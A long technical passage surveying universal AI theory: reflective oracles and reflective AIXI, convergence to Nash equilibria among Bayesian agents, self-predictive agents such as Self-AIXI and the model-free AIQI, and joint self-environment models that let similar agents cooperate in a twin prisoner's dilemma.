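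Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start instead from uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values each prize. A rational player randomises only if both moves have the same expected value. Suppose player 2 predicts, after ten rounds, that player 1 will choose heads with probability 0.127. Player 2's two moves then have the same expected value only if its valuations of the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation.

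There are finitely many histories of ten rounds, so there are finitely many such equations. If the valuations come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. Player 2 therefore makes a definite move. If player 1 predicts it, player 1 makes a definite move too. But no pair of definite moves is stable, so at least one player must be predicting badly.

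This version assumes that players care only about the next reward, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers farsighted players and every learning rule. Play may still look like an equilibrium to an outside observer. If each player expects the opponent to keep choosing each move as often as in the past, and responds to that, the frequencies of moves in matching pennies approach the equilibrium, although neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

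### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle O answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult O themselves. The question (T, x, p) is whether program T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle has to meet two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, O answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, O answers no.

In all other cases O may answer at random. If a program always stops with output 0 or 1, O may do so only when the program outputs 1 with probability exactly p.

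A program can query the oracle O about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what O answers. If O answers yes with probability y, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If 1 − y were above 1/2, O would always have to answer yes, so the program would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − y were below 1/2, O would always have to answer no, so the program would always output 1, also a contradiction. So y must be 1/2, which means that O answers yes or no at random with equal odds and the program outputs 1 half the time. If the threshold in the query were 0.3 instead of 1/2, O would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

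Some programs run forever without any output. Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle O has to divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so it assigns output 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find this probability by asking whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. O thus turns the semimeasures that these programs define into probabilities that add up to one.

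Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point theorem closely related to the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds ever longer tables of answers. At stage k, a table gives each of the first k questions a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^(−k). The algorithm checks a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps. If a table has no consistent extension, the algorithm goes back and tries another. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the algorithm goes back to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers converge. A reflective oracle is also weaker than a halting oracle, because its random answers obscure whether an arbitrary program stops.

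### Reflective AIXI

An agent can use O to choose between two actions α and β. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + Q(h, α) − Q(h, β)),

where the action-values are those of optimal play under its beliefs. It asks whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If one action is better, the agent always takes it. If they are equally good, O may randomise, and either choice is optimal. The agent therefore never has to recognise a tie, which was one of the obstacles to computing AIXI's policy.

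In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. For player 1, heads is worth q and tails is worth 1 − q, so the formula gives q, and player 1 asks whether q is above 1/2. For player 2, the formula gives 1 − p. If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads and player 2 would then always choose tails, so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails and player 2 would always choose heads, so q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is 1/2. Player 2 must then also be indifferent, so p is 1/2. Together, the two players behave like the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium of any one-round game.

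Reflective AIXI applies the same method to environments that last forever. Its class contains every environment that a program with access to O can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture over this class is also in the class once O has completed the mixture's probabilities. They also prove that a program with access to O can compute a Bayes-optimal policy. An environment that contains another reflective AIXI therefore has a positive weight in the mixture.

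The environment that rewards only deviations no longer causes a contradiction. It can run a copy of the agent's policy and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent's action first differs from the copy's. The copy gets its own random answers from O, so the two actions can differ even though the policy is the same. If all of the agent's choices were deterministic, it would never collect the reward, although it would keep expecting to gain by deviating. The agent must therefore sometimes randomise, and its action eventually differs from the copy's.

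### Convergence in a known game

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) corrects and extends the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues. It finds a missing step in the earlier paper's use of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Leike and colleagues thought the theorem applied immediately once they had constructed a class of environments, but it needs a class of policies and a way for each player to have beliefs about all of them.

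Their class contains every policy that a program with access to O can compute, which includes all computable policies. To represent an unknown opponent, a player needs one policy ζ in the class that covers all the others, so that for every policy π,

ζ(h) ≥ w(π) · π(h).

Here ζ(h) and π(h) are the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions in history h, taking the percepts as given. The convergence theorems for ξ depend on the same kind of inequality.

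A weighted sum of all policies would satisfy this, but under the universal prior the weights add up to less than 1. To predict the next action from such a sum, a program would have to divide by a number that it can approximate only from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program g that refers to its own completed form. It gives action a the probability

g(a | h) = Σ_π w(π) · [π(h) / ζ(h)] · π(a | h),

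and ζ is what results when O completes g. Completion can only raise probabilities, so ζ(a | h) is at least g(a | h). Multiplying both by ζ(h) cancels the division and gives

ζ(h a) ≥ Σ_π w(π) · π(h a),

where h a is the history with action a added. Each term of the sum is therefore a lower bound on ζ(h a), as required.

If every player uses ζ as its model of each opponent and plays a best response that a program with access to O can compute, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Then, for any ε > 0, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with probability 1. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs. They also don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper treated that knowledge as necessary.

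In matching pennies with γ close to 0, both players end up choosing heads with probability close to 1/2, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and no reason to prefer a random one. The deterministic best responses are typically not in the class, because no program can compute them even with O.

### How the oracle class avoids the impossibility results

Wyeth and colleagues restate Nachbar's result as a conflict between four properties of a class of policies. The first three are that players learn to predict one another, that simple changes to a policy, such as renaming the actions, produce another policy in the class, and that the class always contains a nearly best response for every player. The fourth, purity, requires that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that picks only actions to which the random one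 gives more than a fixed minimum probability.

The oracle class lacks only purity. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues use a policy that at step t asks O about the t-th program and does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Every deterministic policy in the class appears in the list of programs, say as the t-th, and at step t it picks an action that the contrary policy never takes. In the matching pennies argument, player 1's best response σ now depends on the oracle's random answers. Player 2 can ask O about σ but gets a separate random answer, so player 2 can no longer reverse every move.

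Foster and Young's theorem fails to apply for a different reason. It assumes payoffs from a continuous range, while the oracle results assume that a program can compute the payoffs. There are only countably many computable payoffs, and a countable set has probability zero under any continuous distribution, so the two results are compatible. The players still need exact ties between actions to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues argue that ties are possible because O determines how to complete programs that may not stop, and so has enough influence over the exact value of each action. The oracle results don't cover people whose preferences can be arbitrary real numbers, but the restriction to computable payoffs excludes very little for artificial agents whose rewards come from a program.

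Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, avoids Nachbar's result without using oracles. He argues that convergence requires players to learn only optimal play, not every policy in the class, and shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to discover which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest, though either could win every round by adapting to the other. Dogmatic priors, which predict endless punishment for any deviation, can keep both players repeating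 these patterns forever. Both players predict their own percepts correctly but never learn what would happen if they deviated.

Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Each player's personal environment, which consists of the game and the other players, belongs to the reflective class. Since Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, a player's expected gap from the optimal value tends to 0. The gap is never negative, so the probability that it is at least ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε. When the expected gap has fallen to 0.001, a player is within 0.05 of a best response with probability at least 98 per cent. The probability that every player is within ε of a best response therefore tends to 1 in any computable game, even if the players begin without knowing that the others exist. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights have to sum to exactly 1, because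 otherwise sampling an environment may fail.

This equilibrium is weaker than the one that fully informed players can reach. If the players know the game and one another's policies, there are policies with access to O that are best responses after every history, including histories that never occur. Learners, however, may respond badly in situations they have never met. As with a single agent, the theorem does not count reward that the players can no longer obtain, so players who have led one another into a trap still count as in equilibrium.

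### The shared oracle and the missing rate

All of these results assume that every player uses the same oracle, although the definition allows many. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road and get a reward only if they choose the same side. Each asks the oracle whether the other chooses left with a probability above 1/2. One oracle makes both always drive on the left, another makes both always drive on the right, and a third makes both choose at random with equal odds. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a one-round game has an oracle that produces it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, as conventions and communication can for people. Matching pennies doesn't illustrate this because it has only one equilibrium.

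The assumption of a common oracle also matters for learning, because a player whose beliefs cover the policies computable with O may give no weight to an opponent that uses a different oracle. Only the policies that need no oracle are sure to belong to every such class. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a common oracle for separate players. They consider it more reasonable for one agent that models itself, and suggest more speculatively that members of a common culture might share something similar. The theorems establish that equally powerful agents can predict one another without contradiction, but they give little reason to expect this of agents that different people designed separately.

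The other difficulty is computation. With the limit-computable oracle, the equilibrium policies are limit-computable too, whereas AIXI as originally defined is not. The main obstacle is that nothing limits the computing time within a round. The first ten questions to the oracle already have about 10^30 possible tables of answers, and the algorithm may revise a table much later. The number of rounds matters less. By the reasoning behind Solomonoff's bound, if the opponent has two moves and its policy has weight 2^(−1000), the total expected squared error in predicting it is at most about 347, however long the game lasts. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real agents will have to treat mathematical facts about one another's programs as uncertain.

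## Agents that predict their own behaviour instead of planning

An agent that can predict others of its own kind can also predict itself, which could let it skip most of AIXI's planning. AIXI's expectimax tree takes a maximum over actions at every future step, because AIXI has to work out what it would do at that step. An agent that can already predict its later actions only has to average over possible futures, and it can estimate that average by sampling. If returns lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 simulated futures give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many branches the tree has.

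Such an agent compares only its possible next actions. It estimates how much reward each would bring if it afterwards behaved as usual, and takes the best. Each choice improves on its usual behaviour by a single step, but the improvement then becomes part of its usual behaviour, so the next prediction starts from a better policy. If no change to a single action would help after any history, then

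V_ν^π(h) = max_a Q_ν^π(h, a) for every h.

This is the Bellman optimality equation, so π is optimal. The difficulty is that the equation must hold for every h, while an agent sees how it behaves only in the situations it reaches.

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use part of this idea. They train a network to predict the moves that their search selects, and the network then guides later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) goes further and describes an agent that does no deep search at all.

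### Self-AIXI

Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture ζ over policies, which serves as its self-model. Each policy π in the class has a weight ω(π | h), and

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

ω(π | h a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

Only actions change the weights of policies, and only percepts change the weights of environments. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q_ξ^ζ(h, a), the return it expects if it takes a now and follows ζ afterwards. When it evaluates an action, it first updates ζ as if it had taken that action. One formula in the original paper omits this update, an omission that Wyeth and colleagues think was probably unintended.

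Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a ticket or 0.4 in cash. If it takes the ticket, it can then redeem it or throw it away. A redeemed ticket pays 1 if tickets are genuine, and ξ assigns probability 0.9 to tickets being genuine. The self-model contains two policies, both of which choose cash or ticket with equal probability. The careful policy has weight 0.375 and always redeems a ticket, while the careless policy redeems one time in five. The agent adds up the rewards in the round without discounting.

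The self-model predicts that the agent would redeem a ticket with probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The ticket is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the agent takes it. Redeeming it is then worth 0.9 and throwing it away is worth nothing, so the agent redeems it. This yields a reward, which rules out the environment with worthless tickets, and the careful policy's weight rises to 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. Over the next three rounds, the ticket's value rises to 0.8, 0.95 and then 0.99. Self-AIXI thus reaches the same behaviour as AIXI by observing its own actions. AIXI would have valued the first ticket at 0.9, because it plans to redeem it.

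If the careful policy instead starts with a weight of 0.2, the agent expects to redeem a ticket only 36 per cent of the time. The ticket is then worth 0.32, and the agent takes the cash. Both policies take cash equally often, so the agent learns nothing about itself from this choice and takes the cash in every later round too.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard. Let π_S be Self-AIXI's policy. For every environment μ in the class,

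E[V_ξ^∗(h) − V_ξ^{π_S}(h)] → 0,

where the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in μ. This does not mean that it finds the best policy for μ, since AIXI itself may stop exploring too early.

The proof assumes that π_S belongs to the class of policies that ζ mixes. The self-model then learns to predict the agent's actions, and the gain still available from changing one action tends to zero. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes meet this condition. As with AIXI's policy, adding π_S to the class doesn't help, because that changes ζ and therefore π_S itself.

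Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle O, which they built for games, also works for Self-AIXI. When the self-model is the ζ for that class, a program with access to O can choose Self-AIXI's actions, so the class contains a version of π_S. The construction works best if the environments may use O too, because no program can list all environments whose next-percept probabilities are computable to any desired accuracy.

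The other assumption is harder to justify. Let Δ(h) be the gap between the best value under ξ and Self-AIXI's value. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if the expected gap after the worst next action is at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, with 1 + α below 1/γ. For γ = 0.9, the gap after the worst action can be at most about 11 per cent larger. If changing one action can gain less than β on average, the condition limits the total expected gap to

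β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

Without this condition, an agent might be close to the best *next* action and still far from the best policy, because it misjudges what it would do after an action it never takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes.

Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In the paper's "sink or swim" example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. It would much rather stay put than drown, and it isn't sure that it would swim once it was in the water, so it never jumps in and never finds out that it would have swum.

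A grain of truth doesn't remove this problem. Suppose we add the agent's true policy to the self-model in the ticket example. This policy always takes the cash but would redeem a ticket if it had one. As the agent keeps taking cash, the true policy gains nearly all the weight. But to evaluate the ticket, the agent updates ζ as if it had taken the ticket, an action to which the true policy gives probability zero. The true policy's weight therefore becomes zero, and the careful and careless policies determine the prediction as before.

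Meulemans and colleagues used this kind of failure to prove the conjecture false. They consider agents that search k steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. They construct a universal machine whose shortest programs all describe a policy that always goes "up". Eight such programs, with codes of 1 to 8 bits, are enough to give this policy 99.6 per cent of the prior weight. The machine also favours policies that go back up after k "downs" in a row.

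For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.85, while "down" gives 0 the first time and 1 for each further "down" in a row. Going down forever has a value of 0.9. An agent that expects to go back up after one "down" values going down at only 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is less than the 0.85 it expects from staying up. It therefore goes up, which confirms its self-model. In Meulemans and colleagues' construction, the agent never converges to AIXI even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

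Like the dogmatic priors for AIXI, the construction depends on a specially built machine, so it doesn't show that Self-AIXI fails on a natural one. It does show that no proof can cover all universal machines without a further condition. Meulemans and colleagues show that a search whose depth grows without limit avoids the problem, but this brings back the computation that self-prediction was meant to save. Wyeth proposed a simpler condition, that the agent is nearly certain of both the true environment and its own policy. A note on the theorem now marks it as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it does not take.

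### Predicting returns without an environment model

Kim and Lee avoid the assumption by making the agent explore. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), also does without an environment model. Algorithms that learn values or policies directly are called model-free and are common in practice, but whether one could be optimal in general environments was an open problem. AIQI, which Kim and Lee presented at a conference in August 2026, is the first model-free agent proven to be optimal in such environments.

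AIQI predicts a rounded version of its own return. For an action at step t, this is

z_t = ⌊M · (1−γ) · (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1) r_{t+H−1})⌋ / M,

where H is the horizon, M is the number of return levels, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number. A mixture ψ of return-predictors gives the probability of each level after a history and a possible action. AIQI's estimate of the action's value is the average level:

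Q̂(h, a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z | h a).

With probability 1 − τ the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random. The agent itself never simulates future percepts, but its predictors use past observations, and a predictor could contain a program that simulates the environment.

The predictors learn from past returns, but recent returns aren't known yet. With H = 3, the return for step 12 depends on the rewards of steps 12, 13 and 14, so it is not available at step 13. Kim and Lee solve this by periodic augmentation. They insert a return into the history only every N steps, with N at least H, and use N separate mixtures, one for each position in the cycle. If N = 4, the mixture for step 13 uses the returns of steps 1, 5 and 9, the last of which needs rewards only up to step 11. The mixture for step 14 uses the returns of steps 2, 6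 and 10.

A period of N = H would be enough to make predictions, but the proof requires a longer one because it also involves what the agent would predict in imagined futures. For steps up to N − H ahead, the relevant mixture uses only returns that are already known.

### From accurate predictions to good actions

AIQI needs its own version of the grain of truth condition. Each mixture must include the true probabilities of the agent's returns, which depend on its policy and therefore on the mixtures themselves. Reflective oracles again provide a class that meets this condition. The return predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 as the history grows, by the same Blackwell-Dubins theorem that applies to ξ.

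This convergence holds on the histories that the agent produces, and random exploration extends it to the others. If there are |A| actions, AIQI takes each with probability at least τ/|A|, so it follows any sequence of l + 1 actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^(l+1). A large error along an unusual sequence would therefore raise the agent's average error, so once the average error is small enough, the error along every short sequence must be small too. This argument does not apply to Self-AIXI, which may never take the action that it misjudges.

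Accurate values make the agent's preferred action nearly the best one, given how it will behave later. The remaining one-step gap is at most

2 · (prediction error + 1/M + η) + 2τ,

where η is the discounted weight of everything beyond the horizon. Kim and Lee then relate the gap from the optimal value to this one-step gap. The full gap now is at most γ times the expected full gap after one more step, plus the one-step gap. Repeating this L = N − H + 1 times gives

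full gap ≤ γ^L + Σ γ^l · (expected one-step gap l steps ahead), summed from l = 0 to L − 1.

The futures in this sum follow the actions whose value most exceeds that of the agent's own behaviour. The agent often would not choose these actions, so the proof needs accurate predictions away from its usual path.

For a permitted gap of ε = 0.1, the theorem's requirements come to:

| Setting | Requirement | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
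|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | at most ε(1−γ)/10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Return levels M | at least 10/(ε(1−γ)) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Horizon H | smallest H with γ^H ≤ ε(1−γ)/10 | 66 | 917 |
| Period N | at least H + log_γ(ε/5) | 104 | 1,307 |

With γ = 0.9, L is 39 and γ^L is about 0.016. The discount factors γ^l add up to less than 10, so rounding, the cut-off at the horizon and random exploration each contribute at most 10 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.02. Even with another 0.02 from prediction errors, the total stays within 0.1.

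With these settings, AIQI's value is eventually within 0.1 of the optimal value, with probability 1, in every environment for which it has a grain of truth. In the limit it also comes within ε of AIXI's value under the mixture ξ. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. With two actions, the proof requires the predicted probability of every future event to be within about 5 × 10^(−130) of the truth, because it has to cover sequences of 39 exploratory actions. The agent may do well long before its predictions are that accurate, but the proof doesn't show this.

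Like other agents that never stop exploring, AIQI is prone to falling into traps. If one of two actions always leads into a trap, an agent with exploration rate τ = 0.001 has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps.

### The repaired proof for Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee apply the same argument to a version of Self-AIXI that acts at random with probability τ. If ξ covers the true environment and ζ covers the agent's policy, the joint predictions of ξ and ζ converge to the truth along the agent's history. An error in an action's value is never larger than the largest error in the predicted probability of a future event. As with AIQI, exploration then extends this accuracy to sequences that the agent seldom follows, and the chain from one-step gaps to the full gap completes the argument.

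This proof is simpler because actions and percepts arrive without delay, so Self-AIXI needs no periodic augmentation, rounding or fixed horizon. As the prediction errors vanish, only the loss from exploration remains, and the final gap is at most 2τ/(1−γ), which is 0.02 for τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. The result no longer needs the "sensible off-policy" condition. It is also stronger than the original in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment instead of with AIXI.

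In the ticket example, one accidental ticket is enough to end the agent's distrust of itself. Redeeming it raises the careful policy's weight from 0.2 to 0.56, and the next ticket is worth 0.64. This is consistent with the counterexample from Meulemans and colleagues, which concerns an agent that never explores. Self-AIXI can therefore escape a bad self-model either by exploring or by searching ever deeper.

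Both proofs still require a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the agent's hypotheses about its own behaviour must include its actual policy. AIXI only needs its class of environments to include the true one, because it computes its later actions instead of predicting them. An agent that predicts its actions instead of planning them therefore has a self-reference problem that AIXI does not have, and the known general solution uses an oracle that no practical agent could consult.

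### Learning from another policy's data

AIXI is self-optimising, so if any policy can learn to act well from histories that another policy produced, AIXI can too. Catt and colleagues prove this for Self-AIXI only by also assuming that its self-model already performs nearly as well as the policies that succeed. They had not found an interesting class of environments and policies that satisfies this assumption.

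AIQI does not have the property. Kim and Lee's counterexample uses rounds in which the reward comes at the end. In a version with two steps per round, the reward is 1 for choosing action 1 twice, 0 for choosing it first and something else second, and 0.3 for starting with any other action. The data come from a policy that, after starting with action 1, chooses it again only 15 per cent of the time. The average reward is therefore 0.15 for starting with action 1 and 0.3 for starting with anything else.

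AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts with another action, earning about 0.3 a round when it could earn 1. The prediction describes what would happen if the other policy chose the second action, but AIQI would have chosen a better one. AIXI keeps what it learns about the environment separate from how anyone behaved in it, so it can work out that choosing action 1 twice is best.

### Tests on small games

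Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in MC-AIXI-CTW by replacing the random actions in its simulated futures with predictions of its own actions from a second context-tree model. They ran the original and modified agents once on each game for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision, and scored each agent by its average reward over the last 2,000 steps.

| Game | Random continuations | Self-predicted continuations |
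|---|---|---|
| Maze with a mouse | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker (shifted reward scale) | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the first three games, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. The evidence is thin because there was only a single run per game. The original agent also scored surprisingly low in the maze, where Veness and colleagues had reached 1.28 with the same number of simulations and a quarter of the experience. The test shows that self-prediction can guide a search, but it doesn't show that self-prediction can replace one, because both agents still searched.

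Kim and Lee's test does remove the search, and their agent, AIQI-CTW, predicts returns with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the same games, with eight random seeds each. Both agents used horizons of 4 steps in rock-paper-scissors, 2 in Kuhn poker and 12 in the grid. AIQI-CTW used 9 return levels in the first two games and 13 in the grid, and its exploration rate fell from 0.999 to a minimum of 0.01. MC-AIXI-CTW ran 200 simulations per decision in the first two games and 40 in the grid.

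Kim and Lee report that AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time in all three games, though they show only learning curves and no table of scores. The comparison favours AIQI-CTW in some ways, because it could take 100,000 steps while MC-AIXI-CTW stopped at 10,000, and because Kim and Lee had cut the planner's simulations in the grid to save time. According to its settings, MC-AIXI-CTW was also still choosing at random about 95 per cent of the time when its learning period in rock-paper-scissors ended. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation. AIQI-CTW ran with far fewer return levels than the theorem requires and with N = H, so its results support the method but do not test the guarantee.

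## Modelling the agent and its world together

Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI agent predicts its own actions, but its beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the environment. If it finds that it tends to cooperate, it learns nothing about whether another agent will. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Two agents of similar design can then treat their own choices as evidence about each other, and can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that they won't.

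### Planning with a mixture of universes

Let M again be the mixture of universes λ, whose weights w(λ) change with every action as well as every percept. M gives two kinds of prediction. The self-model M(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a next, and the environment model M(e | h a) is the probability of percept e after that action. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises value under the environment model after every history:

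V(h) = max_a Σ_e M(e | h a) · [(1−γ) r + γ V(h a e)].

Wyeth and Hutter's agent, Joint AIXI, plans in the same way, so each action it considers changes the weights of the universes. If every universe is deterministic, considering action a eliminates all the universes in which the agent takes a different action. The agent picks the action whose remaining universes give the highest expected reward, as if its choice determined which universe it was in.

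This calculation requires M to give every action a positive probability after every history. If M(a | h) is zero, M(e | h a) is zero divided by zero, and the agent can't compare a with its other options. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe that generates actions and percepts at random is enough to meet it, but the resulting forecast may still be poor. If every other universe rules out an action, the random universe gets all the weight when the agent considers that action, so the agent expects random percepts to follow.

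M also needs a grain of truth, so it must give positive weight to the universe that combines the agent's actual policy with its actual environment. If it does, both the self-model and the environment model converge to the truth along the agent's history. As with Self-AIXI, the agent's prior affects how it acts, and therefore what it has to predict.

### Why a simplicity prior links similar agents

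Suppose that universe λ combines policy π with environment ν, and that the environment contains another agent. Let w(π) be the total weight of all universes with policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of all universes with environment ν. The degree of functional similarity in λ is

S(λ) = log₂ [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))].

It is zero if the prior treats the policy and environment as independent. Its average over the prior is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

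For example, suppose two agents each cooperate or defect. The prior gives 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases, so each agent cooperates with probability 1/2 overall. S is then 0.68 bits when the agents act alike and −1.32 bits when they don't, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. An agent that ignored the link would give each case a probability of 1/4, and its average logarithmic loss would be 0.28 bits higher. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in general, using the link never increases the loss averaged over the prior. It increases the loss in some universes, such as the mixed cases here.

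A simplicity prior creates such links because a program that describes two similar agents can reuse code. If K is the length of the shortest program, then roughly

S(λ) ≈ K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ) + constant.

If a policy and an environment each need 1,000 bits but share a 900-bit subroutine, a program for both needs only about 1,100 bits. S is then about 900 bits plus the constant.

The main theorem on similarity is that, under Solomonoff's prior, the policy and the environment always have positive mutual information, and that for any given number, some policy-environment pair has a higher degree of similarity. This holds for every universal machine and every way of encoding programs, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. The theorem covers universes that give every history a positive probability and whose policy and environment can each be produced by a separate program,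 which may use an oracle.

The proof builds an artificial family of policies and environments that share a long computation. A second theorem extends the result to any infinite family with shared subroutines, provided another program can work out each subroutine from the behaviour of the policy or the environment alone. Neither theorem establishes how similar the agent is to a particular opponent.

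### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards, which fall outside the usual range from 0 to 1:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. By evidential reasoning, the two actions are worth

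cooperate: 3q

defect: q · 1 + (1 − q) · 5 = 5 − 4q.

The agent cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. In the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, q is 0.8, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. The agent can cooperate without being sure that it faces a copy. If it believes with probability p that the other agent is an exact copy, and otherwise expects it to choose by coin flip, then q = (1 + p)/2, and it cooperates when p is above 3/7.

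A causal reasoner treats the other player's choice as fixed. If x is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defecting is better by 1 + x for any x, so a causal reasoner defects even when it is certain that it faces its twin. Two causal twins therefore get 1 each, while two evidential twins get 3 each.

### Learning that the other agent is a copy

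Usually no one tells an agent that it faces a copy of itself, so it has to work this out from their interaction. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the next reward. Each agent gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating against an independent opponent and 1 less against a copy, so an agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

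Let α be the prior probability of a copy. Otherwise, the agent assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same set. Let m_k be the prior probability that a random policy defects in the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k),

because a copy was certain to match the agent's moves, while an independent opponent did so only with probability m_k. For instance, suppose that a tenth of policies, by weight, always defect against a defector, and that half of the rest stop defecting in each round. With α = 0.2, the agent's belief changes as follows:

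| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.54 |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. With α = 0.05, the probability never rises above 0.34, and they defect forever. In general, they eventually cooperate if α exceeds m/(1 + m), where m is the limit of m_k. This threshold is 1/11 in the example.

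An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can also cooperate with its twin, so joint beliefs are not strictly necessary. Suppose the agent gives probability α to an environment that copies its moves, in which its cooperation *causes* the other to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that the threshold for α is the same as with joint beliefs, though the agent is wrong about why cooperation works. They find a large α harder to justify for this environment than for a universe with two identical agents. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because an environment that returns the agent's own move has a very short program. Joint beliefs matter most when the agent already knows that both players choose at the same time and neither move can affect the other.

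### Embedded equilibria

Each equilibrium concept has to specify what would happen if an agent deviated. In a Nash equilibrium, the other agents' policies would stay the same. Mutual cooperation in a single round is never a Nash equilibrium because either player could gain by defecting while the other still cooperates.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture, and each mixture correctly predicts the histories that the agents actually produce. If an agent is certain to cooperate, however, its mixture gives defection a probability of zero, so the prediction of what would follow defection is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define this prediction using a sequence of mixtures that all give every action a positive probability and that approach the agent's actual mixture. Suppose each mixture in the sequence gives probability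 1 − ε to both agents cooperating and ε to both defecting, and ε shrinks to zero. Under each of these mixtures, the two agents always choose the same action, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

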